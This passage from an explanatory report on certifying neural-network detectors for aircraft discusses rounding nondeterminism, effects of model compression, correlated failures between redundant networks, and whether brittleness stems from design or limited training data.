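The network installed on an aircraft is a converted copy of the one its developers trained, and arithmetic on the aircraft's computer can give slightly different results. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 when calculated from left to right, but 0 if the computer first adds the 1 to −100,000,000, because rounding removes it. Chips split long sums in different ways, and the same chip may split them differently depending on how many inputs it processes together.

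Such differences can spread in language models because each word affects the next. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt 1,000 times, always took the most probable next word, and got 80 different answers. When its engineers fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were the same. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues reported the same year that the accuracy of a smaller reasoning model could vary by up to 9 percent with the number and type of processors and the number of inputs processed together.

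An aircraft detector has fewer steps in which a rounding error can grow. In a 2018 survey of methods for image networks, Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi of Google found that converting networks to 8-bit numbers kept accuracy within 2 percent of the original across many designs. Accuracy is an average, so losses on particular images can be larger. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues found that shrinking image networks worsened performance mostly on a small set of unusual images, and made the networks more sensitive to blur and noise.

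A phone's camera may affect an image classifier's output more than the phone's processor does. Eyal Cidon and colleagues (2021) photographed the same scenes with several phone models and ran the same classifier on each phone. For between 14 and 17 percent of the images, at least one phone gave a different classification. Differences in how the phones processed and compressed their photographs were a major cause.

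Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that a network could violate a property that a verification program had proved, because the proof had ignored rounding errors. Fixing the order of calculations would avoid some of the problems that rounding errors cause, and the tests that learning assurance already requires for the converted network could catch others. If the original and converted versions of a detector agreed on all of 10,000 independent images, then by the rule of three their rate of disagreement would be below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence.

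### Two networks instead of one

Engineers have long dealt with unreliable parts by installing more than one. Suppose that two networks each fail once in 1,000 cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one case in a million. But if 30 percent of one network's failures are also failures of the other, both fail in

0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003,

or three cases in 10,000, which is 300 times as often.

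Failures overlap because some cases are harder than others for every network. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee derived a formula for this in 1985. If θ is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given case, and p is its average over all cases, then

probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ.

Suppose two networks never fail on 99.8 percent of images, and each has a 50 percent chance of failing on any image in the remaining 0.2 percent. Each network then fails on one image in 1,000, and the probability that both fail on the same image is 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. Half of each network's failures are therefore shared, even though the two networks fail independently on any particular image.

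Real image networks can share about half of their errors or more. As Jordan notes, earlier research found that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. With only two possible labels, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each has error rate e and they share a fraction s of their errors, they disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − s). Setting this equal to e gives s = 1/2. The ImageNet comparisons by Yan and colleagues imply more overlap. The smaller network misclassified 81 percent of the images that the larger one got wrong, compared with about 30 percent if their errors had been independent.

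Using networks from different makers may not prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures and makers differed. Varying the training may work better, at least for images. In 2021, Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that the more two image networks differed in how they were trained, including the data, the less their errors coincided.

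Programs written independently by people can also fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. The programs were good, and six passed all of a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on two tests. The programmers had often made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

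Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, recommend combining networks that differ in architecture, sensor type or training data. Neither they nor Forsberg and colleagues, whose landing design relies on several monitors, measure how many failures the combined components share. By the rule of three, showing that a second network shares at most 1 percent of the first one's failures would take about 300 independent failures of the first network, none of them shared by the second. A second network can still be worthwhile without such evidence, because even if it shares 30 percent of the first one's failures, it catches the other 70 percent. But a safety case should not multiply the two failure rates, because that assumes the networks fail independently.

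### Particular designs or learning from finite data?

If brittleness came from particular designs, an authority could wait for a better design. Sämann and colleagues separate weaknesses that come from the principles of current networks from those that come from how people develop them. They put the choice of architecture in the second group because, they argue, all architectures rest on the same principles.

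Several findings suggest that a network's behaviour depends mainly on its training data. Random seeds affect behaviour most in conditions where the data do not determine it, and separately trained networks share many of their errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this more directly by building a training set in which only faint patterns, meaningless to people, matched the labels. A network trained on it classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. Such patterns are therefore real regularities in the data, and training for accuracy alone does not penalize a network for using them.

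Design affects how brittle a network is. In Jordan's experiments, removing 80 percent of the training images lowered average accuracy as much as training without altered copies of the images, such as flipped or shifted ones, but training without the copies produced 3.5 times as much variation between runs. Doubling the learning rate from its best value increased the variance in true accuracy about fivefold. Baherwani and colleagues found that one alternative architecture learned an artificial pattern ten times better than the usual design for language models, though only on a single task. People also learn from limited experience, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that humans would score well above the best network in their study.

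The most likely explanation is that finite data leave much of a network's behaviour undetermined, and its design and training determine the rest. If so, better designs should reduce brittleness, but no choice of layers or learning rate would remove it in conditions that the data didn't cover and the designers didn't anticipate.

An experiment with the aircraft detector could test this. Researchers would train five architectures with 20 seeds each, first on images without snow and then with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 snow scenes added. They would measure how much the copies of each architecture vary over snow and how many misses the architectures share. If both fell at a similar rate for every architecture as snow scenes were added, the shortage of data would be the cause. If one architecture did well over snow without training on it, and did equally well in other conditions that an outside team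 chose afterwards, the brittleness of the others would be a fault of their design. Developers would then have a reason that an authority could accept for at least one of their choices.
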